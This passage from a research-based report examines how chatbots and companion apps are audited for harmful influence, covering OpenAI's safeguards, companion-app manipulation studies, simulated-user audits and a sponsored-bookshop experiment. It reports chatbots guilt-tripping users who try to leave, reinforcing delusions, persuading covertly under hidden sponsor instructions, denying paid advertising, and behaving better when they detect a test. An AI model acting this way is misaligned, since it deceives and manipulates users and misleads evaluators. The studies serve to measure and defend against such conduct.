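Adler welcomed the October statistics as a small step but criticized the lack of historical comparisons. In *Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next, he asks OpenAI to report on mental health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. Georgetown Law had already asked which measures OpenAI uses to approve a release, what score a model needs and how the April update had performed.

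OpenAI said these were initial estimates that might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It also warned that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". The warning is fair, but this lack of comparability would make a later improvement hard to interpret. If the rate of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, the reason might be a safer product or a narrower definition. OpenAI could solve this by running the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations. If the old one gave 0.15% and the new one 0.10%, readers would know that the change in definition explained the whole difference.

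The company's posts of 28 April, 7 May and 14 May 2026 describe new safeguards but do not update the three percentages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the 2025 head counts are out of date even if the rates have not changed.

OpenAI has, however, widened what it looks for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI models that search stored chats for users whose mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behavior in conversations where the user's mood worsened. The method can find faults that nobody thought to test for, which would have been valuable in April 2025.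 But because it starts from unhappy users, it might miss people who enjoy being steered, as those in the A/B test enjoyed the flattery.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared anonymised information about real mental health conversations with an outside research organisation, Transluce. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic and released a privacy-preserving dataset describing the conversations. Its evaluation, published in August 2026, covers more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. These results are independent evidence that ChatGPT's models have improved, although Transluce could test the withdrawn GPT-4o only through the developer interface.

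### Alerts to parents, trusted contacts and the police

ChatGPT could not alert anyone when Brooks asked it to in May 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may receive a warning if software and then human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but they cannot read the chats.

Adults can now choose someone to be warned about them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

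1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers examine the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason for concern and no extracts from the chat.

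An alert of this kind is triggered by signs of self-harm, so it would not cover a delusion like Brooks's unless he had also talked about hurting himself.

A single conversation may not contain enough to reveal that someone is in danger or may harm others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about sensitive matters. OpenAI designed them to address acute danger, not to detect gradual changes in someone's beliefs.

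An outside test in October 2026 cast doubt on the alerts to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The test suggests poor recall, at least on new accounts. It cannot measure precision, because that would require knowing how many warnings to real parents were justified. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in the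 same week.

Alerts also mean that strangers read private conversations. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI writes that reviewers have limited access and must keep what they see confidential. They may look at the surrounding conversation and at the user's behaviour over time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers unable to keep up with the disturbing messages. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were also reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

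OpenAI may refer threats to other people to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that the company said in August 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report and disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not break down the number. Without a breakdown, a rise in the next quarter could mean that more users were planning violence, that the software had become better at finding them, or that reviewers had become quicker to call the police.

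## Companion apps tested from outside

Researchers can test a companion app without the provider's help by posing as a user. In a simulated-user test, a researcher or a program chats with the app and records its replies. The test uses no real user's messages, so it does not intrude on users' privacy. Testers can also present the same situation to several apps, which they cannot do with donated logs.

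Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the companion app Replika. Their procedure had the usual steps:

1. Build a persona. Language models wrote descriptions of people at risk, such as someone with depression or an eating disorder, and a clinical psychologist chose the nine best. Each persona then filled in a psychiatric questionnaire, and all nine scored in the severe or clinical range.
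2. Hold the conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the persona's messages, and another program typed them into the app. Each account began with 40 exchanges of small talk, because apps can treat new accounts differently. The persona then raised risky subjects in scenarios of up to 15 turns.
3. Code the replies. A language model labelled each reply by type and by whether it was harmful.
4. Repeat. Juneja and Lomidze ran 25 scenarios and collected 1,674 replies.
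5. Compare apps. They ran a smaller analysis on Character.AI, which also tended to go along with the user's emotions.

Researchers judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten, but that figure is based on only about 30 replies. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so neither figure is an estimate of how often real users receive harmful replies.

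### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps at a more ordinary moment, when the user wants to leave. They first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was above half among some of the longest conversations.

In each audit conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the next reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two of the researchers coded every reply.

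| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a well-being app that De Freitas and colleagues included as a contrast, and the share falls to 31.2% when Flourish is included. Samples of 200 give margins of error of about five to seven percentage points for the other apps, so the results are too imprecise to rank PolyBuzz against Talkie or Replika against Character.AI. The testers talked to a random selection of popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so each of their percentages combines results from different characters.

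De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. They then tested five of these on 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Participants sent a goodbye, received a reply chosen at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after Jessie's reply |
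|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user needs permission to go | 13.4% | 1.59 |
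| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye. Fear of missing out had the largest effect, raising the average time spent after the goodbye from 16 seconds to 98. The paper's claim that manipulation can increase engagement "by up to 14×" also comes from this tactic. But each tactic was represented by a single reply, so the result may depend heavily on the wording. In the fear-of-missing-out reply, Jessie wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", and people would naturally ask what it was.

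People can send more messages after a manipulative reply even though they still want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered such a reply. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to reconnect later, writing "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt.

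A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of five and 15 minutes. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after both, which suggests that a short test is enough to study this tactic. The result is less informative about guilt, which may need a longer relationship to take effect.

Whether the replies count as manipulative depends partly on the definition, since a friend might also ask "You're leaving already?" The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had written the categories themselves. A fourth experiment gives better evidence. In it, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

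The same experiment shows why a company that relied on complaints to detect influence would probably overlook the tactic that holds people longest. Restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, had no detectable effect on either. In a 2026 summary, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

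De Freitas and colleagues establish what the apps wrote, but leave open whether the replies came from the developers' instructions or emerged from training, and whether the designers knew how common such replies were.

### Thirty simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

Mental health conversations are harder to stage than goodbyes, and the replies are harder to code. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models rather than companion apps. Many people use general-purpose models for emotional support.

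They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. This gave 30 profiles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. A conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. They ran each profile three times with each of the nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation for "concerning behavior" from 1 to 10.

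Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania, lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and rose as conversations went on. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's Grok 4 had the worst score of all. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly less concerning replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that ordinary supportive behaviour can become harmful when it reinforces a person's particular problem, as when a chatbot validates the suspicions of someone with psychosis.

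Simulation also let the researchers rerun a conversation with one change, which nobody can do with a real user's log. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. For at least five turns afterward, the model's replies were less concerning by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The effect is modest, but it shows that one concerning reply can make others more likely.

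The description "clinically validated" rests mainly on 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Ten of them stated a specialty or type of practice, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, and with one another's at only 0.41. The second figure limits how high the first could be. If each rating combines an opinion that doctors share with independent error, even a perfect measure of the shared opinion would correlate with one doctor's ratings at only

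√0.41 ≈ 0.64

The automated scores therefore reached about 77% of the possible maximum (0.49 ÷ 0.64). That is respectable, but the doctors did not see whole conversations, so their ratings cannot confirm that the program recognises harm that builds up over several turns. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 complete conversations and agreed with the program more closely, but he had helped to write the profiles, so his agreement is less independent.

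Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02, in a test where Claude models played both the user and the judge. To check for favouritism, the researchers repeated its conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still better than the 3.02 that GPT-5, the runner-up, had received in the original test. They say this rules out favouritism, but the two figures come from different judges. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rescored all 810 conversations, and its scores largely agreed with Claude's (r = 0.91), which is stronger evidence against favouritism.

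### The tested system and the real one

Weilnhammer and colleagues reached the models through an API, the connection that developers use to build their own software. This makes a large test practical but leaves out the hidden instructions, safety filters and memory that a consumer product may add. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* gave GPT-4o the same opening prompts through the API and through the ordinary ChatGPT website. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, and the website referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so an auditor can't correct API results by assuming that the real product is always safer. One API model also reversed its behaviour within two months under the same name.

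Testing the real app solves only part of this problem, because a companion app can influence people through more than its messages. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines the screens of five popular companion apps and finds many game-like features and "dark patterns", designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. A test that records only the chat would miss these features. Recent models also often identify conversations as possible tests, and may behave better as a result.

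The simulated user is another source of error. The doctors in the clinical audit rated the simulated messages fairly realistic, averaging 4.15 out of 5, but they judged one message at a time. A persona may write believable messages and still confide far too quickly. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to correct this with simulated users who reveal private matters only after the companion has earned their trust, and who can withdraw when it lets them down.

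Researchers can also base simulations on real conversations. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) expanded a small amount of real data into 2,240 simulated conversations covering 16 chatbot behaviours. People who judged the conversations found chatbots less likeable and less trustworthy when they showed companion-like behaviours such as validation. This surprising result may not hold for someone who receives the validation personally. Anthis and colleagues recommend using real and simulated data together.

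### Changes over days and weeks

Even a realistic persona in the real app usually lacks a long shared history. Juneja and Lomidze's 40 exchanges of small talk provide some history, but some real relationships are far longer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* analyses 47 donated Replika transcripts with a median length of 30 turns and a mean of 564, because a few are extremely long.

That study, by Chu, Wu and colleagues, compares these transcripts with 98 from Character.AI and with the chats of 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. A language model sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or asking for help, and chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated the probability of each type of reply to each state using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the goals that best explain a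 system's observed choices. On most of the data, counting the replies works about as well.

When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than the companion apps did, by 25 percentage points over Character.AI and 30 over Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts cover 112 characters. The apps attract different users and the transcripts were collected in different ways, so the apps themselves may not explain all of these gaps.

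GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the last. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, and it rarely challenged what they said. A test that sent fixed prompts to a new account would have recorded only the first week's behaviour.

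Chu and colleagues interpret the decline as gradual disengagement. Their labels for follow-up questions are fairly reliable, with precision and recall both at 80%, and the mix of users' states stayed stable. But GPT-4.1 had access to earlier sessions in this study, so it may have generated fewer follow-up questions because it already had more information about the users. The study also followed only the GPT-4.1 group over time, so the result doesn't show that companion apps change in the same way.

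People's feelings about a chatbot can change even when the chatbot doesn't adapt to them. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another group's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.15 points on a scale where the average was 4.2. They also came to find it more competent and useful. These increases did not differ detectably between the groups, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

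A simulated user could not have revealed this, because a program can record that the chatbot's replies stayed the same but does not grow attached to the chatbot or begin to trust its advice. The explanation is still an inference, because the trial assigned personalisation at random but gave everyone five sessions. The daily topic also changed, and people answered the same questions repeatedly. Giving some participants fewer sessions would have tested the effect of exposure directly.

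Personalisation did make some difference. In the logs, the rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster among those whose chatbot had a memory. They did not report more intimate conversations than the other groups, so self-reports alone would have missed this. Both personalised groups were also less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much can feel intrusive, but that cannot explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions given to the personalised chatbots may have caused the difference.

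### What a companion says about itself

An auditor who cannot see a companion's memory might ask the companion what it remembers and how it has changed. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested such answers from Lita, a Japanese-speaking companion they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. They compared Lita's description of itself with the users' opinions and the software's records and source code.

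Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes on how Lita itself was changing. The program kept all 253 facts, as intended. It was also supposed to combine similar entries in the other two kinds and assign them higher confidence, but it never did. It looked for entries that shared at least three words, and it separated words at the spaces. The Japanese entries had no spaces, so it treated each one as a single word and never found a match.

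As a result, Lita discarded 296 of its 402 observations about users, or 73.6%. The heaviest user lost the most, keeping 12 of 61 observations, while the lightest kept 10 of 15. Users could not see this happening, and they rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale and its memory of past conversations somewhat higher. But only one of the nine accepted its claim to be changing and growing through its conversations.

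Some of Lita's claims about itself were accurate. It described itself as sensitive to sound, and words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it sent unprompted, compared with 3.5% of the users' messages. Anyone with the transcripts could check this. Claims about memory are harder to check, because a user notices when a companion recalls something but not when it deletes an observation. Allan Brooks had the same difficulty checking ChatGPT's claim that it had alerted OpenAI.

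The Lita study shows that a companion can talk convincingly about a process that never ran, and that its makers can miss the fault. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered it four months after they had prepared Lita's self-description for the study. With one faulty program and nine users, the study cannot show how often companions misdescribe themselves. An outside tester could test a companion's recall by mentioning a fact and asking about it a week later. To find out what the companion had discarded, the tester would need the logs and source code, which the makers of commercial apps seldom share.

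## A shopping assistant with hidden sponsors: what users notice

An auditor who has neither logs nor source code can still ask users whether a chatbot steered them. Their answers are hard to check unless someone knows the chatbot's instructions. Salvi and colleagues at Princeton University knew the instructions because they had written them. In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book in an online shop, then asked whether the shop had seemed biased.

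### Five versions of one bookshop

The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. For each person, a program randomly selected 20% of the displayed books to be sponsored. On average, these books suited readers no better than the others, so if participants chose sponsored books much more than 20% of the time, the difference must come from how the shop presented them.

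Each participant used one of five versions:

- Search: an ordinary search page listed sponsored books at the top of the results.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in neutral language.
- Persuasive chat: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Labelled chat: the chatbot had the same instructions, but participants received a warning about them and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
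- Concealed chat: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

Salvi and colleagues recorded whether each person chose a sponsored book, and whether the person then kept it or swapped it for $1 in cash. They also asked whether the person had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and people who noticed nothing score zero.

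| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

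Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade users had a very large effect. Even when it concealed its persuasion, it drew far more people to sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did.

The overall detection score is roughly the product of the two columns before it. For the persuasive chat:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

If everyone who noticed the bias had named the right books, the score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had noticed it and been as accurate as those who did, the score would have been 80.1%. The score was therefore low mainly because most people didn't notice the bias. The accuracy figure is a kind of precision, not recall, since a person who saw three sponsored books and named only one of them scores 100%.

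Part of the reason may be that much of the steering consisted of what the chatbot left out, which is harder for shoppers to spot than gushing praise. If a shopper has never heard of a book, a flat description makes the book itself seem dull. In the persuasive chat, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbot attached caveats or warnings to the other books far more often, or described them so flatly that it gave no reason to read them. Conversations in which it treated the other books this way were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, although this is a correlation.

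An auditor with the transcripts and a list of the sponsored books could easily have found the same pattern, even in the concealed version that few users noticed. The concealed chatbot still wrote 29 more words about each sponsored book than about each unsponsored one, whereas the neutral chatbot described the two groups in almost the same way.

### Labels and a warning

Laws on online advertising rely heavily on disclosure, so the labelled chat is the most relevant version for regulators. The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower in the labelled chat than in the persuasive chat, not a significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have helped somewhat. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because Salvi and colleagues ran the persuasive chat in January and the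 labelled one in February, with different recruits.

Even with a warning and a label on every promoted book, only 39.9% of people reported bias. Some of the others may have seen the label, judged the advice fair and answered no. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed that a book was promoted without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments, which were in the sentences around the label.

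These results come from a single session with cheap books that participants did not pay for. Salvi and colleagues also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, although real shoppers can. But a real advertiser would match products to readers instead of choosing them at random, and might persuade more people.

### What a complaints-based audit would see

Suppose 1,000 people use the concealed chat, another 1,000 use the neutral one, and one in ten of those who notice bias complains.

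| Out of 1,000 users | Concealed chat | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a sponsored book | 407 | 268 |
| Notice any bias | 146 | 107 |
| Complain | 15 | 11 |

At least 261 people in the concealed chat choose a sponsored book and notice nothing (407 − 146). The auditor receives 15 complaints, compared with about 11 if the chatbot had described every book neutrally. The gap between two such counts typically varies by about five through chance alone, so the auditor can't conclude anything from a difference of four. Even in the experiment itself, the difference between 14.6% and 10.7% was not statistically significant.

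A larger shop would collect enough complaints to measure a real difference, but only if it also ran a neutral version of the assistant. Without that comparison, an auditor who sees 15,000 complaints from a million customers can't tell how many of them a neutral assistant would also have received.

The content of the complaints is more useful than their number. Per 1,000 users, the detection scores are equivalent to 95 people naming the right books in the concealed chat and 36 in the neutral chat. In the experiment, these books would differ from person to person because the program picked new sponsored books for each session. A real sponsor would normally pay to promote the same product to everyone, so complaints about that product would accumulate, and an auditor could then search the logs for it.

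### Where self-report fails

Self-report can fail because people do not notice the influence. This happened with purchases in the bookshop and with opinions in experiments on writing assistants. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social questions with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, yet most were unaware of the bias or its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

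Users can also notice a product in a reply without realising that it is being advertised. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised adverts into its replies, and gave 179 people a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of those who received adverts noticed products or brands in the replies, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people with labelled adverts did not notice the label, and no more than four people clicked on it.

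Users who notice influence do not always resist it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's first choice. For half of the participants, it framed the same evidence around their circumstances and values. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%.

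These participants recognised the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in how they rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, correctness and willingness to return. Asking users directly about influence would therefore have revealed the effect, but a customer satisfaction survey would have missed it. It is less clear whether these people should have resisted, since several rankings were defensible and a personal framing can be useful, although the AI would have argued just as readily for the opposite order.

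A much smaller experiment points the same way. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the researchers detected no drop in how far their opinions moved towards its position. Because the disclosure always came halfway, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. With only 24 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real change in how far opinions moved.

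Users can also prefer replies that contain hidden adverts. In the advertising experiment, people using GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models, rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none. Each version had only about 30 users, so the size of this preference is uncertain. Some people mistook the advertising links for references. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, two of the researchers write that the adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, although many users preferred the replies with adverts.

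Flattery has a similar effect. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic answers more and often called them "objective" or "fair". Princeton's shoppers rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one. Satisfaction scores, like the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's audit, would not have revealed the persuasion.

People may also misremember where an idea came from. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked 1,000 people who had written with a one-sided assistant whether it had inspired or changed their argument. About 20% of those who disagreed with the assistant's opinion thought it had influenced them, compared with 34% of those who agreed. The second group had accepted more of its suggestions, which may be why they were more aware of the suggestions.

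A writer who accepts a suggested phrase and builds the next sentence on it ends up with a paragraph that feels like her own. The later writing-assistant experiments support this explanation, because the suggestions changed attitudes more when people wrote with them than when they read them as fixed text. However, participants in both studies answered questions about influence only after they finished writing, so the results cannot separate people who forgot a suggestion's origin from people who never noticed its slant. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to question some writers during the task and others weeks later, when most audits would reach them.

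### What only users can report

Despite these limits, users know things that no log contains. Tang and colleagues describe someone who asked their chatbot for help with a cover letter. The chatbot had to advertise the design program Canva, so it wrote that the applicant used Canva to make classroom materials. In a transcript, this looks like an ordinary detail about a teacher. Only the applicant knew whether it was true, and they objected to it.

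Users can also report distress. Some participants in that experiment "felt angered and felt tricked" when they noticed the advertising label, and one complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Others asked it to stop, so the log recorded some of the annoyance. But people who close the window in disgust look the same in the log as people who have finished.

Harm that follows a conversation is even harder to see in a transcript. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI said it had hurt their finances. Some may blame the AI for a loss that the market would have caused anyway, but a provider that reads only the chats would not learn of the losses.

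Users may regret a choice only after someone tells them about the sponsorship. At the end of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat and by a non-significant 1.2 points after search.

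Five points is small partly because it is a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the persuasive chat, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or one in six, exchanged it for cash. Five others switched from cash to the book. Some of the 152 had chosen a book that was not sponsored and had no reason to reconsider, so the rate was probably higher among people with sponsored books.

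Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created "genuine conviction" because people kept their books at similar rates. This is generous, since more than 60% of people in every version preferred a dollar to their book. Readers who would be content with any of several novels would also keep each of them at about the same rate. The result suggests that most people lost little by being steered towards a different book. It would be less reassuring for a pension or a medical treatment, where the second-best option can be much worse.

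The debriefing is itself a useful audit method. The auditor tells people what the system did and asks whether they would decide differently, rather than asking whether they noticed any influence. To do this, the auditor needs to know the system's instructions accurately, and the way the auditor describes them could itself provoke regret. In the labelled chat, people knew about the sponsorship from the start, and the debriefing still lowered the rate by 5.0 points.

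### DISARM: warnings inside the chat

If people fail to notice influence on their own, software might point it out while they are still talking. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built such a tool, called DISARM. It adds several things to an ordinary chat window:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explains the tool.
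2. A small tag appears under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic and gives the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. A "Scan" button highlights the phrase in question, names the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains how it may work and what hidden aim it may serve.
4. A summary, designed like a nutrition label, shows the share of replies with such tactics and the aims behind them.

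An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. The 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, so Smith and colleagues made everything after the opening notice optional.

The researchers then tested DISARM on 488 people who wanted advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push each person towards a harmful belief, for example in favour of high-risk investments. Participants rated how true the belief was from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of seven to ten messages. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3. DISARM could therefore have removed anywhere from about half of the effect to all of it.

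This result is much better than those of labels in the bookshop or warnings with writing assistants. One plausible reason is that DISARM marks and explains the persuasive words, whereas a "Sponsored" label marks only the product. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of DISARM together, so the opening notice alone might account for much of the benefit.

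Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and DISARM displayed these notes instead of relying on a detector. The tool would lack this advantage in practice. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). A language model used as a classifier hardly agreed with them (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11).

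A working detector would still raise false alarms. Suppose a user receives 20 replies a day, one reply in 100 is manipulative, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Over 50 days, she would see eight correct warnings and about 50 false ones. She might learn to ignore the warnings or stop trusting good advice.

The experiment cannot show which is more likely, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. With DISARM, people rated the chatbot lower on all ten measures, including how capable it was. That reaction was appropriate here, but a person who had become suspicious of everything would have given the same ratings. Giving some participants an honest chatbot with a few false tags would have tested whether the tool improves people's judgment or only lowers their trust.

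Even with accurate tags, users often didn't resist the chatbot. Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of messages and disputed its claims about six times as often. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, although those who already agreed with the chatbot had less reason to object. Smith and colleagues worry that the tool could become a "protective honeypot" that keeps people in a harmful conversation because they feel protected, and they suggest that it should sometimes help users leave.

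For now, accurate flags of this kind require access to the chatbot's plans or instructions. A provider with a hidden commercial aim has that access but little reason to show users the flags. An independent auditor with the same access could compare the instructions with the replies, without relying on users to notice anything.

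## Coding agents that favour their maker's services

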